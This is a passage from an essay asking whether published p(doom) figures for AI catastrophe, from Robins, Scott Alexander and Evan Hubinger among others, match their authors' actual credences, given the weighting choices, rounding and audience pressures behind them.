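He says most of the rise came from this change of method. The old factors would have reduced 42.22% to 3.8%. He also calls the 60% weight largely arbitrary and says he could have made the adjustment on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much these choices affect the estimate.

| Adjustment to the inside view of 42.22% | Result |
|---|---|
| The three factors from 2025 | 3.8% |
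| 60% weight on superforecasters, averaging log-odds | 4.9% |
| 80% weight, plain average | 9.1% |
| 60% weight, plain average (published) | 17.42% |
| 40% weight, plain average | 25.7% |

The 42.22% probably isn't his credence. He told Shapira that an earlier version of the figure was what he would think if he were alone in a room, with no other people or history to consult. The figure resembles Nadia's opinion of an argument she can't fault but doesn't fully believe. The post attacking p(doom) makes a similar distinction. Its author can't tell a concrete story in which superhuman AI goes well, so in that sense his number is 100%, but it drops a lot when he allows for his own ignorance.

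There is a better case that 17.42% is Robins's credence, because he presents it as his view after considering everything. But he says he is going with the 60% weight "for the purposes of having a headline number". That sounds like acceptance in Lennertz's sense, and like Zelda's $50 tip. The 17.42% may have later become his credence, if he now relies on it when he thinks about AI.

"A few per cent" seems a fair description of his credence in 2025. He had a range of 1% to 5% before he calculated anything, and his later gut estimates fell inside it. He also recalls that the inside view "seemed far too high", which suggests that he already had some level of confidence to compare it with. There is no similar evidence for 2026, because he doesn't say how 17.42% compares with his gut feeling. His choices wouldn't be much evidence either, because he told Shapira that he would support largely the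 same policies whether his number was 1%, 5% or 15%.

His two explanations of the original factors also differ a little. In the interview, he denied choosing them to bring the number down. A year later, he wrote that the number had seemed too high, so he had reduced it. Both could be true, since he might have noticed it was too high and then looked honestly for the reason. But people are often wrong about what caused their judgements.

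### Numbers with an audience

Some people say openly that the number they give isn't quite the one they have. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he has stuck to 20%. He now sees a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development. If a pause removed the danger completely, his number should fall to

0.6 × 20% = 12%

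He doesn't think it should fall that far, partly because a pause might only delay the danger. He writes that his "real" probability is a few points above 20% if there is no pause, and a few points below 20% once he allows for one. He says 20% for both because numbers like 18% annoy readers. He also admits that he may be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low.

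Alexander seems to claim that he can detect differences of a few percentage points in his own confidence. He may only be reasoning that a possible pause must lower the risk somewhat, in which case he knows the direction of the difference but hasn't felt its size. Either way, by his own account, 20% is not his exact credence. Robins may have had almost the same credence when he published 17.42%. Robins shows his arithmetic to two decimal places and Alexander rounds to avoid complaints, so the number of digits depends more on how each man likes to present a number than on how precisely he knows his own credence.

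In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the probability was ">10% within the next decade". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported growing questions about p(doom) after the company's warning. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked sarcastically why people don't just make up a number.

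These are objections to the number as an estimate of the risk, but it could still be an accurate report of how confident Hubinger is. He gave only a lower bound, so his credence could be 12% or 60%. But Shendruk restates his claim as a "one in ten chance", and then as a chance of more than 10% by 2030, which is four years away, not ten. Someone in Hubinger's position has to expect this, and has reason to choose a figure for how it will sound when others repeat it.

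Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* warns that giving AI a 15% chance of wiping out humanity sounds like making a statement about the world but isn't. It may not be a statement about the speaker's confidence either. *In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts that habitually trading numbers can make people unwilling "to have or share" beliefs that those around them reject. People who hide such beliefs misreport their credences, while those who stop having them may report their credences accurately, but only after those credences have moved towards the group's.

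In both cases people's numbers would cluster, and an outsider could easily mistake this for independent agreement. One researcher who replied to Christiano's list noticed that many of their figures were close to his, and guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative such figures are. The 2022 tournament at least collected people's first forecasts in private, before their teammates could see them. Everyone quoted here answered in public, and most already knew what their friends had said.
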